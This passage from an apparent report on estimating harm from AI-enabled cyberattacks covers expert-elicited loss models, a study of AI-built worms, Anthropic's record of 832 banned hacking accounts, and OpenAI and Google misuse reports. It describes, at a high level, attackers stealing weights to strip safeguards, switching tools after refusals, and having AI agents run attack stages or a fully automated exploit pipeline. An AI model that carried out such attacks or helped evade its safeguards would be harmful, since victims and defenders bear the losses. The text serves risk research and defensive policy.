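The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with researching victims and writing them personal emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no notable rise during 2023 in reports of this kind of attack. The models generally gave much higher losses for AI that solves both tests than for the AI of late 2025.

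The results showed no clear tendency for AI to help either weak or strong attackers more. None of the four factors was consistently the main one across the scenarios, and the number of attempts never was. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, whereas in Righetti's bioterrorism model, intent was the largest source of uncertainty about the chance of an epidemic.

Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking small firms grew, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For sabotage, the number of attackers targeting the larger electricity supplier grew faster, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for the smaller one.

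Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That could happen for a while, but attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help, and the experts acknowledged that the most capable state groups could limit the problem.

The other cause is statistical. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline estimates for the number of groups are 1 (lowest), 10 (most likely) and 100 (highest), which give an average of 23.5. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely number to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 30. The average falls to 13.8, even though the most likely number rose. The SaferAI researchers found this pattern in their results, so the two decreases are poor evidence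 that AI makes anyone safer.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

SaferAI looked for tests that AI had not yet mastered. In late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic gave it, but by mid-2026 the leading models solved nearly all of them. The experts' estimates for a system that masters Cybench were forecasts when they made them, but now apply to AI that people can use.

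In the ransomware scenario, this alone changes little. SaferAI linked Cybench to the steps of moving through the victim's network, encrypting files and obtaining payment, and to the size of the losses. Raising only those factors to their highest values increases the hand-calculated loss from $246 million to about $263 million. The rest of the rise to $555 million depends on BountyBench, which SaferAI linked to the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early stages of the attack. The human experts' estimates were also more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench.

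A test also can't distinguish between models that all score nearly perfectly on it. A system that barely masters Cybench and one that can break into well-defended companies unaided would get the same values for every factor linked to that test. If a model mastered both tests, the estimated loss could not rise above $555 million, however much AI improved. SaferAI considers its reliance on two tests probably the main limitation of the work and plans to add more realistic exercises and incident records.

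Once an AI system masters a test, researchers have a chance to check the forecasts. Murray and colleagues argue that a model should be reviewed if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise appears in yearly figures. Such a check would need to account for changes in defences and policing, and data linking losses to AI are still scarce.

### Profits, defences and the total

In public discussion of the work, a critic argued that it misses effects large enough to change the answer, such as that the number of attacks may rise sharply if they become very profitable. SaferAI's simulation draws each factor separately, so higher profits do not bring in more attackers unless the experts have already allowed for this. In the ransomware table, late-2025 AI more than doubles each group's yearly ransom income, from $2.1 million to about $4.7 million, but the number of groups rises only from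 10 to 12. The difficulty of gaining criminals' trust might explain some of why the increase is so small, but existing groups could also switch to ransomware from other kinds of attack.

SaferAI's researchers accepted the point. They could add links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong the links were, and bad estimates might do more harm than good.

The critic also expected defenders to spend more as losses grew, and attackers to run out of easy targets. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The researchers conceded that this assumption is probably the models' biggest drawback. The National Academies' committee found the same fault in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The assumption matters less for a forecast of the next few months than for one covering several years, in which firms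 could fix the flaws that attackers use.

A more basic objection was that SaferAI might do better to describe an AI system to experts and ask them to estimate the total damage, because they could then allow for profits, defences and anything else they thought important. The researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier, and cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. A breakdown also shows which stage or factor contributes most to the risk, which helps defenders decide what to fix. The researchers admitted that multiplying the separate estimates might cancel any accuracy gained from the narrow questions.

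The critic answered that agreement on the parts is not worth much if the experts still disagree about the total, because they must then disagree with the model that joins the parts, and the method hides this. SaferAI's researchers suggested that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to correct the detailed models, but have lacked the time and money. Until someone does this and compares both with actual losses, the detailed method's main proven advantage is that outsiders can see and challenge each number, as with the count of attempts above.

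### A network in which factors affect one another

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a way to include some of the missing links, with phishing as the case study. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones. In them, test scores feed into every factor and each stage of an attack depends on the one before, but the number of attackers does not depend on how much they earn.

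An invented phishing example shows why such links matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI writes expert-quality messages. If it does, criminals send 10,000 messages and fool 8% of recipients. If it doesn't, they send 2,000 and fool 2%. The expected number of victims is half of 800 plus half of 40, or 420. Multiplying the average number of messages by the average success rate gives only 6,000 × 5% = 300, because it treats the two as independent. Treating skill and intent as independent when they are correlated causes the same error.

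Researchers can also use a full network to reason backwards from evidence. Suppose a surge in well-written scam emails is three times as likely when criminals are using AI as when they aren't. Someone who put the chance that criminals are using AI at 50% should raise it to 75% after seeing such a surge. SaferAI's researchers say they cannot use their simpler network to answer arbitrary questions of this kind, because they built it only to calculate the overall chance of success.

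Jackson and colleagues would combine expert opinion with data by treating each opinion as a small number of imaginary observations. For example, an expert's estimate of a 20% success rate might count as two successes in ten attempts. If researchers then record 30 successes in 100 real attempts, the estimate becomes 32 out of 110, or 29%. The expert's opinion counts for less as the data accumulate, whereas SaferAI's estimates stay the same until someone asks the experts again or revises the model.

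The Berkeley researchers present this as a path towards setting risk thresholds and do not propose a definitive one. They warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, and that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell their products. They suggest testing a network by giving it the information available before a known incident and checking whether it predicts it. This is a tougher test than asking experts whether the diagram looks sensible, although a few incidents could not confirm exact probabilities.

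The extra links also require many more estimates. A variable that depends on three others, each with four possible states, needs 64 separate sets of probabilities. SaferAI's experts each gave 50 estimates for a model with almost no such links, and the researchers had the resources to ask them about only one scenario.

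## A 2026 estimate of the risk from AI-built computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses only three factors, so it needs fewer estimates than a model with more parts. Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the total risk directly, which SaferAI's researchers had wanted to do but lacked the resources to do. Righetti, a GovAI researcher, also wrote the bioterrorism estimate described earlier.

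A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, so its maker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti consider worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many computers, and count only the economic losses. The main precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. North Korea released WannaCry, apparently to collect ransoms. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies elsewhere. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the two most costly cyberattacks in history.

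### Capability, willingness and damage

The model sorts attackers into five classes based on RAND's operational capacity levels. RAND grades operations, but Halstead and Righetti grade actors by the most demanding operation they could carry out, and treat each state as a single actor. For each class *i*, they estimate the chance that its members could build a worm and the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it within a year:

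p_i = capability × willingness

Expected damage per year = [1 − Π(1 − p_i)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model counts only the first major attack of the year because that attack would change what follows, by prompting better defences or inspiring imitators. It also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

Halstead and Righetti compare a baseline, in which AI stops improving, with a scenario they call "Elite Exploit Uplift". In that scenario, anyone can download the weights of an AI model that has no safeguards, and a study finds that the model enables a quarter of professional hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work.

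### Exploits as the bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million computers.

Their best evidence that such exploits are the main obstacle is an April 2017 leak, in which a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry struck four weeks later and NotPetya in late June, both using leaked exploits. The dataset of major worms that Halstead and Righetti use contains no other worms after 2008. Brokers also pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit and usually sell to governments, which suggests that these exploits are scarce and that even some states find them hard to make.

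But the leak also shows that attackers needed more than exploits. The tools were free to everyone, yet both destructive worms came from states, and WannaCry contained serious errors. An unknown author released a third worm, EternalRocks, about a month after the leak, but it did no deliberate damage and its author soon withdrew it. In the survey, the median expert gave a lone professional with an elite exploit and a year to work about a 0% chance of building the rest of a worm, and the median superforecaster gave 7%. By these estimates, most lone hackers would still be unable to build a worm if AI supplied only the exploit. Halstead and Righetti think an AI system that could write elite exploits would probably help with the other work too, but their scenario doesn't specify this.

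### Who would release a worm

Criminals have better ways to make money than releasing worms. WannaCry's ransom accounts received about $250,000, whereas North Korea stole $81 million in an attack on Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. WannaCry would have earned more without its errors, but collecting ransoms from huge numbers of victims is laborious, and a global outbreak attracts the police. The criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention.

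A state that releases a worm risks harming itself and its allies. Russia's NotPetya worm hit Russian companies, and Halstead and Righetti know of no worm that Russia has released since, despite its war in Ukraine. North Korea has few computers exposed to the internet, but a worm could still harm China, its main trading partner.

Individuals have been less cautious. Between 1998 and 2005, they released an estimated four to nine major worms to cause destruction or show off their skill. Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better email filters and faster software updates, not to a loss of interest. However, only two of the early worms in the dataset damaged data, about one every four years, so the record is better evidence that individuals are willing to cause disruption than that they are willing to destroy files.

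For each class, the table gives the estimated chance that at least one member would be willing to release a data-damaging worm within a year.

| Class | Number of actors | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
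| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

In a large enough class, someone is almost certain to be willing. Among a million hobbyists, a 99% chance that at least one is willing requires an average of only about five willing people. That rate is still roughly 150 times the rate of intent to cause an epidemic that Righetti assumed for science graduates. Opinions differ most about organised groups. The superforecasters put the chance that at least one group is willing at 90%, while the authors put it at 4%. If the groups decide independently, each group is more than 50 times as likely to be willing under the superforecasters' estimate as under the authors'.

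Halstead and Righetti say that, in hindsight, they should have made the number of actors a separate factor. Leaving it out matters because they assume that everyone in a class is equally capable, yet in their AI scenario only a quarter of lone professionals can develop an exploit. If 100 lone professionals are willing to release a worm and a quarter of them can build one, about 25 people are both willing and able, so an attack is nearly certain. But multiplying a 25% capability by a willingness of nearly 100% gives only 25%.

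### The baseline by hand

Multiplying the published median estimates of capability and willingness gives these rough yearly chances of a major worm without better AI. The chances for hobbyists and lone professionals round to zero.

| Source of the attack | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
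| The most capable states | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| Any of them | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The totals differ by a factor of nine. The authors and the experts think the danger comes mainly from the most capable states, while the superforecasters worry more about criminals and second-tier states. A government that wanted to deter attackers would need to know who was right. Two attacks between 2009 and 2025 give a historical rate of about 13% a year. The authors' figures imply a much lower risk, although both attacks came from states.

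### How much damage one worm could do

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. A researcher found a kill switch in WannaCry's code that largely stopped it after seven hours, when it had infected about 230,000 computers. NotPetya's makers designed it to keep the damage within Ukraine.

The loss estimates for both are uncertain. The $10 billion figure for NotPetya comes mainly from a study of eight affected companies and their customers. It could be too high because competitors probably gained some of what these companies lost, or too low because the study left out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A separate calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives $2.6 billion.

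For a worst case, Halstead and Righetti first assume that WannaCry kept spreading at its early speed. Thirteen more hours would have cost $3.9 trillion. They reject this figure because defenders would disconnect computers and the worm would run out of new victims. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion, and settle on $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today.

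However, when Halstead and Righetti calculate the results for survey respondents, they give the range as $1 billion to $150 billion. If the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, this change lowers its midpoint from about $39 billion to $12 billion. The choice of range therefore affects the result about as much as the AI scenario does in the survey. They conclude that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack.

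### The pilot survey

GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. A second round in December and January asked only about capability and willingness. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered it, so the experts' column in the baseline calculation depends on four people.

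The organisers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' estimates, which kept those numbers from influencing them. They could not discuss their answers with each other.

The first-round question was about the total risk in 2026. The baseline chances in the table come from dividing the AI estimates by the reported increases.

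| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples in both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. Halstead and Righetti describe the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold, and the medians in the table rise by a factor of 4.5 for experts and 3.3 for superforecasters.

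The direct estimates of the baseline chance are well below the 38% and 26% obtained by multiplying the factors. The $10 billion minimum explains some of the difference, and the change in respondents between rounds may explain some too. But the difference also suggests that people who accept each factor separately may not accept the product, as SaferAI's critic had warned.

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline dollar totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. A few extreme outcomes may explain much of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone would add at least $1 billion a year and perhaps $5 billion. Even a $1 trillion loss is more than six times the authors' upper limit for a single worm.

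Individual answers varied far more than the medians. For every class of attacker, estimates of willingness ranged from near zero to over 60%. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to create an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The survey also compared two other policies against an open release of the weights without safeguards. Under the first, the developer keeps the weights private and trains the model to refuse requests for exploits. Under the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted security organisations get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The public can use a version with safeguards during those four months, after which the developer releases the weights.

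The median expert and median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed about how much. Many expected that refusals would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. More capable attackers might steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. That would undo much of the benefit, because less skilled attackers could buy exploits instead of getting past the safeguards themselves.

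Several respondents thought four months was too short for defenders to find and fix so many flaws. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 90% of users of common software install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. If so, a fix released in the first month would reach most users in time, but one released in the fourth might not. Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in the longer term, because companies could use it to remove flaws before selling their software.

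### What 2026 can show

The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2029 or 2030. These dates soon looked too late. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of known browser flaws. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

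Even so, Halstead and Righetti judged in mid-2026 that AI had not met their condition. None of the exploits Anthropic had reported met all the criteria for an elite exploit, and Anthropic's own specialists had produced them with large computing budgets. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, and the public version, Fable, had strong safeguards against hacking. Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available Mythos without safeguards would meet the condition. They cite no trial with moderately skilled hackers, which would be needed to settle the question.

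No worm on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya appears to have struck in 2026 up to early December. To help people prepare, researchers built a prototype AI worm that learns as it spreads (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). Experts disagreed about how alarming it was (Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*). Halstead and Righetti's model excludes worms that adapt in this way, so such a worm could cause harm without meeting their condition. In October, *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (Ahmed, 2026) described another possible route to AI worms, also based on research and not on an attack. An old worm returned in November, but to distribute other malware (The Hacker News, 2026, *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware*).

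Events in 2026 do not strictly test either set of forecasts. The baseline forecasts were conditional on AI no longer improving, but it did improve. The higher estimates were conditional on a capability that was not freely available, at least by mid-year. Even if the baseline is close enough to compare with events, a year without a $10 billion worm favours the superforecasters' 5% over the experts' 12% by only about 1.1 to 1. If the capability had been freely available all year, the same result would have favoured 15% over 41% by 1.4 to 1.

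Elite exploits turn up more often than major worms, so counting them could give an earlier warning. Halstead and Righetti identified four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024, and five in 2025 alone, in a Google list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used. They sorted the list with an AI model, and nobody outside has checked the result. The count also misses any exploits that remain secret. None of the nine came from a hobbyist or lone professional. If AI starts to remove the bottleneck, exploits from hobbyists and lone professionals should begin to appear on the list, possibly before any of them releases a worm.

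## Records of who has misused AI systems

Estimates of harm from AI misuse rely heavily on judgement about how many people would try to misuse AI and how capable they are. AI companies can observe some of these people, because misusing a model on a company's servers leaves a record of what they asked it to do. The companies ban accounts for misuse and publish reports about some of them.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

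*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an unusually detailed record that Anthropic published in June 2026, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The company banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to classify.

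They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that SaferAI also used. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation seems to be one technique that one account used, however often it did so, rather than a single attack. The counts therefore might not distinguish someone who wrote one malicious program from someone who wrote fifty.

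| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it to spread through a network they had already entered. These figures could help with models like SaferAI's, which estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack separately. But the figures cover only the work that these people gave to Claude. Someone who asked it for malware may have done the rest of the attack by hand, or may never have attacked anyone.

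### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat, which includes the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to another 35 are for the model's ability to enable the harm, and up to 30 are for the actual or potential impact. The total puts the account in a low, medium, high or critical risk tier.

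Unlike the expected-harm formula, which multiplies its factors, this score adds them. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Two invented accounts show the difference.

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author with no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
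| Minor attacker with a known victim | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 3,375 |

Addition works for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, since the malware author may find a victim next week. It is a poor way to estimate harm, though, because an account that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

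The share of accounts in the medium tier or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing and that their activities are becoming riskier. However, they don't give the number of accounts for each half of the year, and the rising share alone does not show that the number grew. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For every 100 low-risk accounts, there were about 50 riskier ones in the first half and 128 in the second. An unchanged population of attackers would have produced the whole increase if riskier accounts had become about two and a half times as likely as before to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones.

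### What set the highest-risk accounts apart

Using AI to move between computers inside a victim's network was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords and controlling computers remotely were also much more common among the highest-risk accounts. The scoring method probably explains part of this pattern, because it gives more points for greater impact, and someone already inside a network can do more damage.

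Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation (0.27). It also made no difference whether people used the chatbot or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which 80% of them had misused.

Skill may still matter among attackers in general, for two reasons. First, Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and could have underrated experts who asked simple questions. Second, the way accounts were selected could hide a link between skill and damage. If investigators notice only attackers who are very skilled or doing obvious damage, the unskilled people they catch will mostly be the damaging ones, so skill and damage will seem less closely related than they are among all attackers.

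One account received the maximum score of 100. It belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the AI carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to probe next. People chose the overall strategy and directed the final removal of data.

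The study does not count how many attackers were low-skill or capable, or how many were criminals or state-linked groups. The closest it comes is reporting that more people of low and middling skill used Claude during live attacks in the second half of the year, not just to prepare for them. This is evidence that AI is spreading existing abilities to more people, but it doesn't show how many.

### Two influence campaigns

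OpenAI's reports describe individual cases in more depth. In October 2026 it announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operatives worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, through a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that those employees, rather than AI, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents.

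The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its AI-written social media comments attracted little attention, although one outlet that ran the articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Such a contractor is hard to classify as either a criminal or a state actor.

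These cases show how hard it is to infer harm from activity. In one Russian operation, operatives said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured a controversial nationalist. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly to news of one such event. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, a level that none of the operations it had previously disrupted had reached (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The rating reflects how far the story spread, not how many people changed their minds. The operatives' own reports are also unreliable evidence, because the operatives took credit for events they had not caused.

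OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. He thought AI had done more for the Iranians, who a few years earlier would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. If he is right, AI saved the Russians time and improved the Iranians' chance of success. An analyst who counted both campaigns as harm caused by AI would therefore overstate its effect, at least for the Russians.

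OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) also reports very different results among the earlier scams and influence operations it covers, all of which used AI-generated content. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, OpenAI believes that impact depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on the AI content alone.

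### Adoption since early 2025

In early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that attackers' observed adoption of AI-written phishing "remain[s] low". This was puzzling, because AI seemed to offer most of what they expected to attract attackers: lower costs, larger operations, less need for skill and a better chance of evading defences. One explanation they considered was that scammers may not want fluent writing, because an implausible message puts off sceptical people early and leaves the most gullible victims.

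Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of the time as assistants for hackers. The models complied with about nine in ten requests and answered roughly half of them correctly. The researchers still judged the risk to be moderate, because the user needed technical knowledge and the help did not allow attacks on a much larger scale. They expected the risk to rise if setting up AI agents no longer required custom software and great skill, or if someone released open-source tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

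Google's reports describe a rapid change since then. In late 2025, Google saw attackers experimenting with new kinds of operation, not just using AI to be more productive. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use. In September, Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reported Google's warning that AI was extending the reach of attackers with fewer resources.

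In November Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no human involved. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out which flaw each fix addressed, and wrote and ran code to exploit it. Google has not named a group or a state. It also saw attackers using open-source hacking frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia, so some attackers no longer have to build such software. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, describes a Microsoft report that lists the automation of ransomware attacks among AI's effects.

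The finding of low adoption is therefore out of date for hacking as a whole, though it was mainly about phishing. In Anthropic's data, phishing became 8.6% less common from the first half of the year to the second, while activity inside victims' networks grew. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's suspicion that writing emails was not what held attackers back.

None of these reports measures the share of attackers who use AI, which would require knowing how many do not. John Hultquist, a chief analyst at Google, came closest to giving a rate when he said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is a working assumption, and "some capacity" could mean anything from translating an email to running an attack.

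Wide adoption also does not show how much damage has followed. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Google's count of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited is more worrying. It averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 in the earlier months of 2026, then reached 22 in August. But August may have been unusual, and the count does not separate flaws that attackers found with AI from the rest.

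### What the records can bound

The table compares the records with the terms of the expected-harm formula.

| Term | What the records can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A rough minimum for one company's service | Undetected users, users of other models, people with several accounts |
| Attempts per actor | That some accounts took part in live attacks | The number of attacks, and what people did after the ban |
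| Chance of success | Examples of successful attacks | Most failures, and most of what happened on victims' networks |
| Harm per success | Some signs of access or reach | Victims' losses |
| Uplift | Which tasks attackers gave to AI | What they would have achieved without it |

Analysts can use a minimum to reject estimates that are too low. If an analyst assumed that only 100 people a year used AI to write malware, Anthropic's 560 accounts would be strong evidence against that assumption, unless each person had five or six accounts. Nobody knows how many attackers went undetected, so the records can't be used to reject an estimate for being too high.

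Downloadable models widen this gap because a person who runs one on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned in 2025 that attackers would become less visible if such models kept pace with private ones. The automated attack that Google reported used locally hosted models alongside leading commercial ones. A fall in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean that attackers had switched to downloadable models rather than stopped.

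Even a large record can badly misstate the chance of success if it captures successes and failures at different rates. Suppose 1,000 people attempt attacks and 50 succeed, or 5%. If investigators document 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the record contains 45 successes and 95 failures, an apparent success rate of 32%. Terrorism databases mostly omit plots that the police foiled, whereas company records contain many attempts that the company stopped, often before any known damage. A ban also ends the record without showing whether the attack would have worked.

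The mix of attackers is uncertain for similar reasons. Otto reports that the automated tools Google found sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Investigators will probably find people who use these tools more easily than a patient spy who asks an AI model a few harmless-looking questions. Assuming that banned accounts are representative of all attackers would then give too little weight to spies, who may be more dangerous.

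### What companies could learn by pooling records

Attackers use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that generate video. Digital Watch reports that some operations continued with other tools after OpenAI's models refused to help. Adding up companies' totals would therefore count some attackers twice, and each company sees only part of what these attackers do.

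If companies could match their records, they could estimate how many attackers they had all missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one company bans 800 attackers and another bans 500, and 100 people are on both lists. The second company has caught one in eight of the first company's attackers. If it catches one in eight of all attackers, there are about 4,000 in total, of whom the two companies have found 1,200 and missed about 2,800.

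This method works only if being caught by one company does not change a person's chance of being caught by the other. Careful attackers may evade both, which would make the estimate too low. Tip-offs between companies would also lower it. If the first company's warnings led the second to ban another 100 people from the first company's list, the estimate would fall to 2,400, although the number of attackers had not changed. Companies would therefore need to record which cases they had found independently. The method would also miss anyone who used only downloadable models.

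Pooling records could improve the other terms if it included evidence from victims. Google already combines records from its Gemini models with investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Anthropic contributed data to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. An investigator at a victim company can see what an intruder took but often can't tell how much AI helped. The AI company may see the intruder's requests without learning what damage followed. Linking both kinds of evidence for the same attacks would show how often AI-assisted attempts succeed and how much damage they do, at least among detected attacks.

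Uplift would remain the hardest quantity to estimate. If Hultquist is right that every attacker now uses AI, there are no current attackers without AI to compare them with, and attacks from before 2023 faced different software and defences. Bans offer a partial substitute for that comparison. If a group attacks as often and as successfully after losing access to AI, the AI was probably not adding much. But a single company cannot tell whether a banned group has stopped using AI or switched to a competitor's model, and even pooled records would not reveal a switch to a downloadable one.

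## Risk tiers that count attackers as well as capability

The companies that keep these records also use risk tiers to decide which safeguards each new model needs. A model enters a higher tier when it reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe the kind of attacker they have in mind for biological weapons, but none of their thresholds includes how many such people there are or how often they would attack.

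### What moves a model up a tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. This resembles the difference between giving existing skills to more people and increasing what the most skilled attackers can do. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the April 2025 framework remained the foundation of its approach.

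Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "critical capability levels". The previous version, from September 2025, defined its misuse levels by the harm a model would add. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the attackers in most detail. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Threshold | Actor named | What triggers it |
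|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices | Meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or doing all the work unaided |
| OpenAI High, cyber | None | Automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
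| OpenAI Critical, cyber | None | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack |
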